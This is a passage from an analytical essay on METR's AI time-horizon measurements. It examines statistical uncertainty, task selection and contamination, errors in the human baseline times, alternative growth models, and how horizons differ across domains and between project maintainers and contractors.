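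The intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about double it. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was much wider. METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January note on limitations, said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because tasks that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other.

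Confidence intervals widen as an agent comes close to passing every task in a suite. Estimating the 50% horizon requires both tasks that the agent usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. If the agent fails only a few tasks, some of the resampled suites will contain hardly any of those failures. The curve fitted to such a sample is still above 50% at the longest task, so the 50% horizon has to be extrapolated beyond it.

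Claude Opus 4.6 reached that point in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, although no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in mid-January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Cotra gave up that forecast as too low, partly because Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. A count like that can show that a model is strong even when the suite can no longer measure its horizon precisely.

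Adding long tasks narrows the intervals around the estimates. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But the intervals come from resampling what is already in the suite, so they don't account for errors in the human times, the choice of curve, or any kind of task that METR never included.

### How much a few tasks can matter

In 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four. The blogger shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours but never on the six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes.

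The topic of every HCAST task is public, so a developer could collect training problems on the same topics and lengthen its model's horizon. It might do this even without METR in mind, since developers want to sell cybersecurity and machine learning skills. Kwa concedes much of this in the January note. Any task that a program can score can also be used for training, so to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies build for training. Kwa also accepts that the selection could be biased because METR mostly writes tasks that current models fail but might manage in a year or two.

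The horizon of Opus 4.6 depends heavily on which tasks are included. In a March 2026 METR note on modeling assumptions, Alexander Barry recalculated models' horizons without the 34 publicly available tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench tasks. On four of those tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time.

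Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Barry found the scores believable because Opus 4.6 does well on optimization problems in general, and he attributed the drop to the small number of tasks. Even if he is right, a few engineering problems made a five-hour difference to the estimate of how long a task Opus 4.6 could handle.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), suspects wider contamination. Of 35 HCAST task families Witkin could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions. METR counts only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1 as public, so Barry's check may have missed some tasks that worry Witkin. Still, the check makes it unlikely that memorized METR tasks explain most models' horizons.

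### The shape of the success curve

Barry wrote the March note after METR found a mistake in its calculation. The software had been penalizing steep success curves, and removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

He also tested the curve by changing the record of Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task of less than 15 minutes. This made its results strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. This happened because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter along its whole length, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon by hours.

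Barry tried about a dozen other reasonable ways to calculate the horizons. For recent AIs, these shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A statistical model simpler than METR's, with the same slope for every AI, made the best predictions on task families left out of the calculation. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices of method.

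### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AIs, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve:

logit p = a − b f(log₂ t)

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It can rise steeply, gently or hardly at all as tasks get longer, but it cannot fall. All the AIs share the same f and b, but each has its own ability a. Barry had tried splines too, but he fitted a separate one to each AI, so each spline had little data behind it.

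In a second version, each task also has a hidden difficulty of its own:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect allows for related tasks that are all harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect allows for differences within the family. The probability of success then depends on the AI's ability minus b times this difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also accounted for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. If METR's runs were independent, an AI's runs on a task would all have the same outcome for about 60% of AI-task pairs. The actual figure is 83%, so extra runs of the same task add much less information than their number suggests.

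To compare the versions, the researchers divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI, on average, than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

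This also affects how fast progress appears to be. Suppose AI ability rises at a steady rate that normally doubles the horizon every four months. Over a range of tasks where difficulty rises only half as fast with each doubling of task length, the horizon would double every two months, even though the AIs were improving no faster.

Nguyen and Fithian do not explain the flat region, but the people METR timed may be part of the reason. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer (quoted in Witkin). One such task might take people longer than another mostly because its instructions are longer, which makes little difference to a language model.

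When the researchers plotted each AI's ability, a, without converting it to a time, the points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996), and better than the researchers' own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability on its tasks but a less good measure of the length of task that an AI completes half the time.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and their calculations do not use release dates. They assume, but do not test, that METR's tasks represent real software work. They warn that the relation between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for longer tasks. TH1.1's tasks go up to 30 hours, and the best horizons that Kinniment and colleagues have since measured on TH2 are longer than that.

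### How accurate are the human times?

All of these calculations treat the human time for each task as exact, but the times are rough. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Someone who wrote an HCAST task complained in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard one.

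Even purely random errors can bias a horizon. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose times are too high, just as the highest scorers on a single exam are likely to have had some luck. A model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it has really done. Barry tried two corrections:

- Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.
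- A method called SIMEX adds extra random error to the human times, measures how much the horizons change, and extrapolates back to what they would be with no error. It cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, but Barry could not rule out a true effect of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

The SIMEX correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models released before Opus 4.5. If that is right, errors in the human times have lengthened only the newest horizons, which would make recent progress look faster than it was.

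In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend. The analysis covered failed human attempts, times based on very few attempts, and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

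A systematic error had a much larger effect. If METR's baseliners were all faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as individual baseliners differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes could then be from an hour and a half to more than eight hours. But at a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size would move a forecast by only about five months.

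### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. A typical professional might need 16 hours for a task that METR lists as eight. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated more than the older models', and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this error and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

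A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the best horizon has risen by n doublings on METR's scale, and the error in human times has grown steadily by e doublings over the same range. The true rise is n + e doublings in the same number of months, so

true doubling time = measured doubling time × n / (n + e)

METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. Suppose the baseliners on the longest tasks were twice as fast, relative to typical professionals, as those on the shortest (e = 1). The tasks would then span about 14 doublings for typical professionals, and the corrected doubling time would be 13/14 of the measured one, or about 7% shorter. Kwa argued in the January note that over such a wide range, even an error that grows with task length would hardly affect the doubling time.

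But the recent trend covers a much narrower range of task lengths. If the same twofold error builds up entirely between one-hour and 16-hour tasks, which are only four doublings apart (n = 4), the true doubling time is 20% shorter than measured. Kwa's note reports a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could misstate how much progress sped up in 2025.

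Witkin expects the opposite error, with the estimated doubling time too short. METR recruited baseliners mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and many of them worked outside their specialties. A specialist can't save much time on a two-minute task but might finish a long one several times faster, so a better sample would reduce the measured times most on long tasks and lengthen the doubling time. If specialists were four times as fast on 16-hour tasks and no faster on one-hour tasks, e would be −2 and the doubling time over that range would be twice as long. METR agrees that its times probably overestimate how long experts need, but attributes this to missing context.

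Both arguments can be right, because they compare the baseliners with different people. An employer who wants to know what an agent could do in place of a typical contractor needs typical contractors' times, while an employer of specialists needs specialists' times.

Witkin also objects to how the baseliners were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest on a task. Only one person could win the speed bonus, so most people earned more by working slowly. Hourly pay probably lengthened the times somewhat, but it would affect the doubling time only if people slowed down proportionally more on long tasks, and Witkin has no data on that.

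The baseliners matter even more if the horizon is defined partly by their failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI's horizon as the longest task on which it succeeds at least as often as the human baseliners do. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But the new measure depends directly on how often the baseliners failed, and they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

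### Different forecasts from the same data

Even with perfect human times, forecasts would still depend on the assumed shape of growth in AI ability. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gave each task in TH1.1 its own difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian later did, and tried four shapes for that growth. All four fitted the results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table gives the average predicted date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals. The 125-year mark comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI will automate coding.

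| Growth of ability | One working month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (constant doubling time) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law (can speed up or slow down) | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
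| Saturating (levels off) | Almost never | Almost never |

Assuming a constant doubling time gave an estimate of 4.3 months, close to METR's. Kwa replied that METR has data back to 2019 and that the more unusual curves would probably fit the early models badly. Moss then added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none closely followed the trend's bend around 2024. The shorter doubling time on TH2 doesn't resolve the question, because METR changed the tasks at the same time.

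Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. For one of the newest models at the time, METR's figure was 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5. Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation because it includes both easy and hard tasks at each length, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR's method describes only tasks of typical difficulty. A statistician who works with METR used a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. An 80% horizon depends on the statistical model far more than a 50% horizon does, but Moss found that even a tenfold difference moves the forecasts by only about a year.

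### A scale for capability

shash42 had a further complaint, that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from METR's method. Using only each model's overall success rate and the lengths of the tasks, without knowing which tasks the model had passed, shash42 could reproduce the trend. A METR employee replied that other success curves also produce an exponential trend, so METR's particular curve can't be the cause. Another commenter explained the result more simply. If the task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of length contains about the same number of tasks, and a model that passes a few percent more of the suite gains about one doubling.

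So a steady rise in the percentage of tasks passed and an exponential rise in the horizon can be the same results on two scales. It is hard to say which scale shows how fast AI is really improving, because that requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains, as with degrees Celsius, and nobody has one for AI capability. If hours of horizon were such a scale, the step from Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would be a larger advance than all the progress in computing that led to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids that absurd conclusion, but it assumes that every doubling is an equal gain, and Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes. The exponential rise might even reflect how long people take more than how AI improves, if the time a person needs multiplies each time a task gets one step harder.

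This objection is strong against claims that AI is becoming twice as capable every few months, or that its ability is accelerating. It is much weaker against a forecast of when agents will complete tasks that take people a month, because a month of human work is a definite quantity however capability is defined. Kwa's defense of the original paper in the January note relies on such a forecast, in which the long-run trend reaches a one-month horizon around 2030.

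## Do other kinds of task show the same horizons and doubling times?

TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks, so the agreement between them is weak evidence about other work. Longer tasks, tasks from other fields and tasks that METR did not write are a better test.

### Longer tasks

By the spring of 2026, METR's suite could no longer reliably measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues introduced TH2 to measure skills relevant to AI research and development. TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an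 MIT Technology Review article.

Most of TH2's human times are estimates, probably because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Four 40-hour attempts at a single task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 at the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid its earlier baseliners. If past failure rates hold, about half of those attempts would fail.

Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the new results. That is between the two recent figures for TH1.1, 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024, so it is not evidence that progress is slower on longer tasks.

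The newest part of the trend is less certain than the rest because it joins horizons based mostly on measured times to horizons based mostly on estimates. The rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is 1.7 doublings. If the TH2 estimates are 50% too long, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is really about 27 hours, the rise is only 1.2 doublings, and the doubling time over that period is about 50% longer than it appears. Over three years of progress, or about ten doublings, the same error would lengthen the doubling time by only 6%.

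### Nine benchmarks from other fields

TH2 still consists of work that matters to AI developers. To see whether the trend holds elsewhere, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks:

- MATH and Mock AIME, which contain competition mathematics problems
- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions
- LiveCodeBench, which contains competitive programming problems
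- SWE-bench Verified
- OSWorld, in which a model operates ordinary computer programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard
- Video-MME, a set of questions about videos
- RLBench, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects
- records of Tesla's self-driving software on real roads

Many benchmarks publish only a model's overall score. A researcher can estimate a horizon from that score by assuming a slope for the success curve, then finding the horizon at which the curve, averaged over the known task lengths, matches the score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 15 minutes and half take an hour, and a model passes 63% of them. With a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling, its horizon is about an hour. With a slope of 0.3, it is about 110 minutes. Horizons estimated this way are therefore rougher than METR's, though a wrong slope matters less for comparisons within one benchmark.

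In mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and horizons were doubling every two to six months. METR's software tasks were typical of this group, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months.

Horizons for computer use were only a minute or two, 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but they were growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, computer use will stay about two years behind software. In 2025, a company that wanted an agent to click through its expense forms would have greatly overestimated what agents could do if it had relied on the software horizon. But it could have forecast when agents would be able to do the job by adding about two years to the software forecast.

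Tesla's self-driving horizon grew much more slowly than the software horizon, by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. At that rate, it would grow a little more than twofold in two years, while the software horizon, doubling every four months, would grow 64-fold. Because the gap widens every year, no fixed correction can turn the software trend into a forecast for driving.

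For questions about videos, the natural measure of human time is how long the video takes to watch. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but a video's length hardly predicted whether a model would succeed. A question about a short clip that needs careful reasoning about everything in it may be harder than a question about an hour-long film that depends on one scene. METR doubted that a time horizon was a suitable measure for video understanding at all.

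### Why the horizon doubled faster on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified covers similar subject matter to METR's own suites, and METR used it in the original study to check the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's summary of that study, gives a doubling time of less than three months on SWE-bench Verified, compared with seven months on TH1.

Part of the difference arises because SWE-bench is too hard for models released before late 2023. Its trend therefore covers only a recent period, when progress on METR's tasks was also faster than average.

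The human times may explain much of the rest. Engineers read each fault and estimated how long it would take to fix, but nobody timed people fixing them. The engineers chose from four bands: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. They were told to imagine a developer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, whereas METR's baseliners had to learn what they needed while being timed.

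Leaving out the time spent learning the code shortens small jobs by the largest proportion. Suppose a newcomer needs an extra hour to learn the code. A fix that takes ten minutes for an engineer who already knows it would take the newcomer 70 minutes, and a four-hour fix would take five hours. The two jobs are 4.6 doublings apart on the engineers' scale but only 2.1 on the newcomer's. If a model progressed from the first job to the second, its measured horizon would therefore double more than twice as fast on the engineers' scale, for the same progress.

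With these invented numbers, a doubling time of just under three months would become about six months. An hour of missing context would therefore be enough to cause the difference, though the example does not establish that the estimates did cause it.

### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

Benchmarks with automatic scoring leave out most of what people do at work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead drew tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, which excluded purely physical work. They collected 12,078 specific examples of 6,648 tasks and had five models from a pool of 41 answer each example.

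People who had done the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how they thought a manager would see them. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The researchers collected more than 60,000 ratings and kept only the examples the raters considered realistic. The raters also said how long each task takes, which for most tasks was between one and ten hours.

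Across all 41 models, 60% of answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Tasks that took people longer were only slightly harder for the models. When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success were 0.27 lower, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. On METR's tasks, the same increase in length would reduce it from 60% to 20% or less.

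The effect of task length also varied between occupations. In about half of the job groups, success fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. In the others, the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. The average success rate ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair.

A time horizon makes little sense on a curve this flat. Mertens and colleagues' fit for usable answers is

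logit p = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀(t)

with t in minutes. Setting the logit to zero gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours for the average model in the pool, many of which were small or old. Setting it to 1.39, for 80% success, gives a horizon of less than three seconds. If the standard is the quality of an average worker, the 50% horizon drops from 100 hours to 2.6, even though the overall success rate falls by only ten points. Nobody should plan around any of these figures. When a curve is nearly level, a small change in its height enormously moves the point where it crosses 50%.

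### How fast did the models improve?

Mertens and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, meaning that a model released 2.7 months later has the same success rate on tasks twice as long. This is shorter than METR's figure for most periods. But between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose only from about 60% to a little over 70%. They estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

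These figures are consistent because doubling the length of a task made it only slightly harder. Success fell by 0.27 logits for a tenfold increase in length, or 0.08 for a doubling. A horizon that doubles every 2.7 months therefore requires an improvement of only 0.08 × 12/2.7, or 0.36 logits a year. On METR's tasks, with a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling and a horizon that doubles every 4.3 months, the improvement is about 1.7 logits a year. By this measure, the models improved four to five times more slowly on the labour-market tasks, although their horizon doubled faster.

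Errors in the data could account for some of this, but their effect on the doubling time depends on the kind of error. If raters sometimes accept bad answers and reject good ones at random, the curve becomes flatter and progress looks slower by about the same proportion, so the doubling time stays roughly the same. Errors in the stated task lengths flatten the curve without making progress look slower, so the doubling time looks too short. If these errors had halved the slope, the true doubling time would be 5.4 months.

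Errors in the task lengths are unlikely to explain the whole difference from METR's slope. The curve is about one-seventh as steep as one with a slope of 0.6. For these errors alone to have that effect, their variance on a logarithmic scale would have to be about six times that of the true lengths. The form of the tasks may matter too. Each model wrote a single text in reply to a written request, so it had fewer chances than an agent working on a program for hours to make an early mistake that ruined later steps.

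Mertens and colleagues compare two patterns of automation. In a "crashing wave", models go quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to passing nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on short and long tasks alike. The results fit the rising tide. The curve of success rate against task length is higher for leading models released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 and 2024, but the two curves are almost exactly parallel. By contrast, larger models had most of their advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

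If the trend continues, the researchers project that by 2030 the best models will produce usable answers to 88 to 97% of the tasks, depending on their length, and better-than-average answers to 78 to 91%. They consider this an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow. They expect large effects on employment but think governments still have several years to prepare. This is a much more gradual change than the 2.7-month doubling time alone might suggest.

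### Is there one scale for all tasks?

The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* objects that the horizon can vary by many orders of magnitude between tasks, so an AI with a one-hour horizon on METR's tasks may still fail at a ten-minute job. Its main example is OSWorld, where people complete about 73% of the tasks and take a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. A model with a 100-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 should succeed at a two-minute task about 97% of the time. In the other direction, models can quickly find a fact in a text that would take a person days to read.

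The second example is not a long task in METR's sense, because many people could each search one part of the text. The same might be true of some questions about long videos. But this doesn't explain why models failed at OSWorld tasks, which are too short to split.

The objection is right about the length of horizons. In mid-2025, computer-use tasks that take a person two minutes were about as hard for models as programming tasks that take two hours. A single horizon for all tasks therefore depends on how much weight each field gets. If software has a 100-minute horizon and computer use a one-minute horizon, the geometric mean is 10 minutes with equal weights and 63 minutes if software counts for 90%. In generalizability theory, choosing the weights is part of defining the universe of tasks, and they can't be determined by collecting more data on either field.

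Doubling times depend less than horizons on how fields are weighted. If the horizons in two fields both double every four months, any weighted geometric mean of them does too. Doubling times were roughly the same for software, mathematics, science questions and computer use, but not for driving.

Human time barely predicted success on the labour-market tasks and the videos. When that happens, the horizon is a poor summary of ability even within a single field. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside any time horizon, especially for new kinds of task and longer tasks. A nearly level curve would be obvious in a plot of success against human time, but not from the horizon alone.

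### Is the faster progress confined to programming and mathematics?

The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from seven months to about four around 2024. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI examined whether other measures show a similar change. It found faster progress on three, all of which draw mainly on programming and mathematics.

Developers have concentrated on these fields partly because a program can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. In this form of training, a model tries many solutions and software rewards the ones that work. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new direction for research, and reports that models have designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Epoch AI warns that work of this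 kind may not have sped up.

However, Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models solve by writing code. A program scores the answers there too, but the models work without external tools, a setup that developers have not focused on in recent training. The acceleration may therefore not extend to all programming and mathematics tasks. This evidence is thin because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI could easily have missed a real change in the trend.

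Progress on WeirdML was still fast. Horizons calculated from it in early 2026 doubled about every five months and were almost four times as long as METR's. A benchmark can show a short doubling time without showing an acceleration, so the two claims need separate evidence.

METR's comparison of nine benchmarks can't show whether AI progress on hard-to-check work has sped up, because nearly all of the benchmarks have easily checked answers. Mertens and colleagues did use human judges, but their trend covers only five quarters, all in or after the period when METR's trend became steeper, so they could measure how fast models were improving but not whether the pace had changed.

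The table lists the horizons of the best models at each date, except in the last row, which pools all 41 models. A dash marks a figure that is missing or would not be meaningful.

| Task set | Date of results | Source of human times | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | March 2025 | Mostly measured | About 1 hour | 7 months since 2019 |
| TH1.1 | January 2026 | Mostly measured, but mostly estimated for tasks of 8 hours or more | About 5 hours | 4.3 months since 2023 |
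| TH2 | November 2026 | Mostly estimated | About a working week | 3.6 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | March 2025 | Engineers' estimates, in four bands | – | Under 3 months |
| Mathematics, science questions and programming | July 2025 | Measured or estimated, depending on the benchmark | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | July 2025 | Measured or estimated, depending on the benchmark | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software | Similar to software |
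| Tesla self-driving | July 2025 | Driving time | – | About 20 months |
| Video understanding | July 2025 | Length of the video | Over 1 hour, but length hardly predicts success | – |
| Labour-market tasks | 2024 to 2025 | Workers' own estimates | About 100 hours for usable answers, 2.6 hours for average-worker quality | 2.7 months |

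## How does knowing the project change what a time horizon means?

Horizons also vary within a single field, because the length of a task depends on who does it. An issue in METR's own code, titled "Reweighting in bootstrapping", described in one sentence a step missing from a statistical procedure. A maintainer of that code fixed it in 20 minutes. A skilled contractor spent 113 minutes on it, and the result still needed changes before METR could use it.

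The contractor lacked the context that a maintainer has. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a maintainer who sees a bug may remember similar ones, and knows which file to open and whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. A newcomer has to work all this out while being timed.

A time horizon therefore depends on whose time is measured. If an agent succeeds half the time on issues like this one, its 50% horizon is 20 minutes when measured by how long a maintainer takes and about two hours when measured by how long a contractor takes. METR uses the time a contractor or new hire would take, so it warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do work that takes an experienced professional eight hours.

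Even METR's own baseline times depend on who was timed and how. The contractors' lack of context lengthens their times, but Kwa and colleagues think these contractors are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the times. For the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, METR timed its own employees and started the clock only after they had read the general instructions.

The blog post *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should have used tasks that require knowledge of a project, and baseliners who have that knowledge, because most software development is high-context. That is right if the question is whether an agent could take over a maintainer's work, but having baseliners work on a project for months before timing them would be very expensive. It is cheaper to measure how much faster a project's regular workers are than baseliners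 who are new to it, then use that ratio to convert the time horizon.

### METR's experiment on its own code

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal METR repository, which the models could not have seen in training. One issue contained two jobs, so there were six tasks. The maintainers had fixed the issues as part of their normal work. Contractors then attempted some of the tasks, and three models attempted all of them, at least five times each. Maintainers graded the results by hand: 0 for a fundamentally wrong solution, 0.25 for one that needed changes, 0.75 for one usable despite small flaws, and 1 for one usable as it stood.

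| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Contractor's score | Average score of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 16 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 6 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 | – | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 | 69 | 14 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 | – | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 19 | 0.75 | 0 |

Kwa and colleagues summarize the ratios as 5 to 18. This range comes from only four pairs of times in one repository, and three of the four jobs took the maintainer five minutes. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because it comes from the 113-minute attempt that METR could not use as it was.

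The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would. The next table applies METR's formula, with a slope of 0.6, to the four tasks that have both times. The models' horizons on METR's main tasks were 9, 29 and 39 minutes.

| Model | Success predicted from maintainer time | Success predicted from contractor time | Actual average score |
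|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The comparison is rough, since the scores include partial credit and the formula predicts the chance of complete success. But predictions from the maintainers' times are far off for all three models.

Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer did this in less than five minutes, but no model succeeded in about 30 runs. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools or had to remind themselves what bootstrapping was, whereas the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

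Maintainers also graded attempts faster than contractors, taking 3.5 minutes on average compared with 8, and they agreed with each other much more closely. If a maintainer spends 3.5 minutes checking an agent's work on a five-minute job and redoes the job when the work is wrong, using the agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because easy jobs took less time to check than the average.

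### Converting contractor time to maintainer time

If contractors take r times as long as maintainers on every task, the conversion is

horizon in maintainer time = horizon in contractor time / r

If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, an eight-hour horizon in contractor time is only 27 to 96 minutes in maintainer time. To reach eight hours of maintainer time, an agent would need a contractor-time horizon of 40 to 144 hours, which is 2.3 to 4.2 more doublings (log₂ 5 to log₂ 18). If the horizon doubles every four months, those doublings would take about 9 to 17 months. At the original paper's doubling time of seven months, they would take about 16 to 29 months.

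GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about 40 hours is equivalent to between 2 hours 13 minutes and 8 hours of a maintainer's work. Ignoring this difference would lead a manager to expect far too much if they assigned the model a maintainer's full week of work, but it would put a forecaster's dates off by less than a year and a half.

The calculation treats every doubling as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found this roughly true above 30 minutes, but none of their tasks was longer than 30 hours. The calculation also assumes that r is the same for short and long tasks, and that knowing the project would help the person but not the agent.

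### Is the ratio the same for long tasks?

AI time horizons probably don't generalize to high-context real-world work. On the four METR tasks, the contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. The ratio of contractor time to maintainer time varies by a factor of more than three across the tasks, while the extra minutes vary by a factor of less than 1.5. This is what we would expect if a contractor spends about 80 minutes learning the project whatever the task, though only one of the four tasks took the maintainer longer than five minutes.

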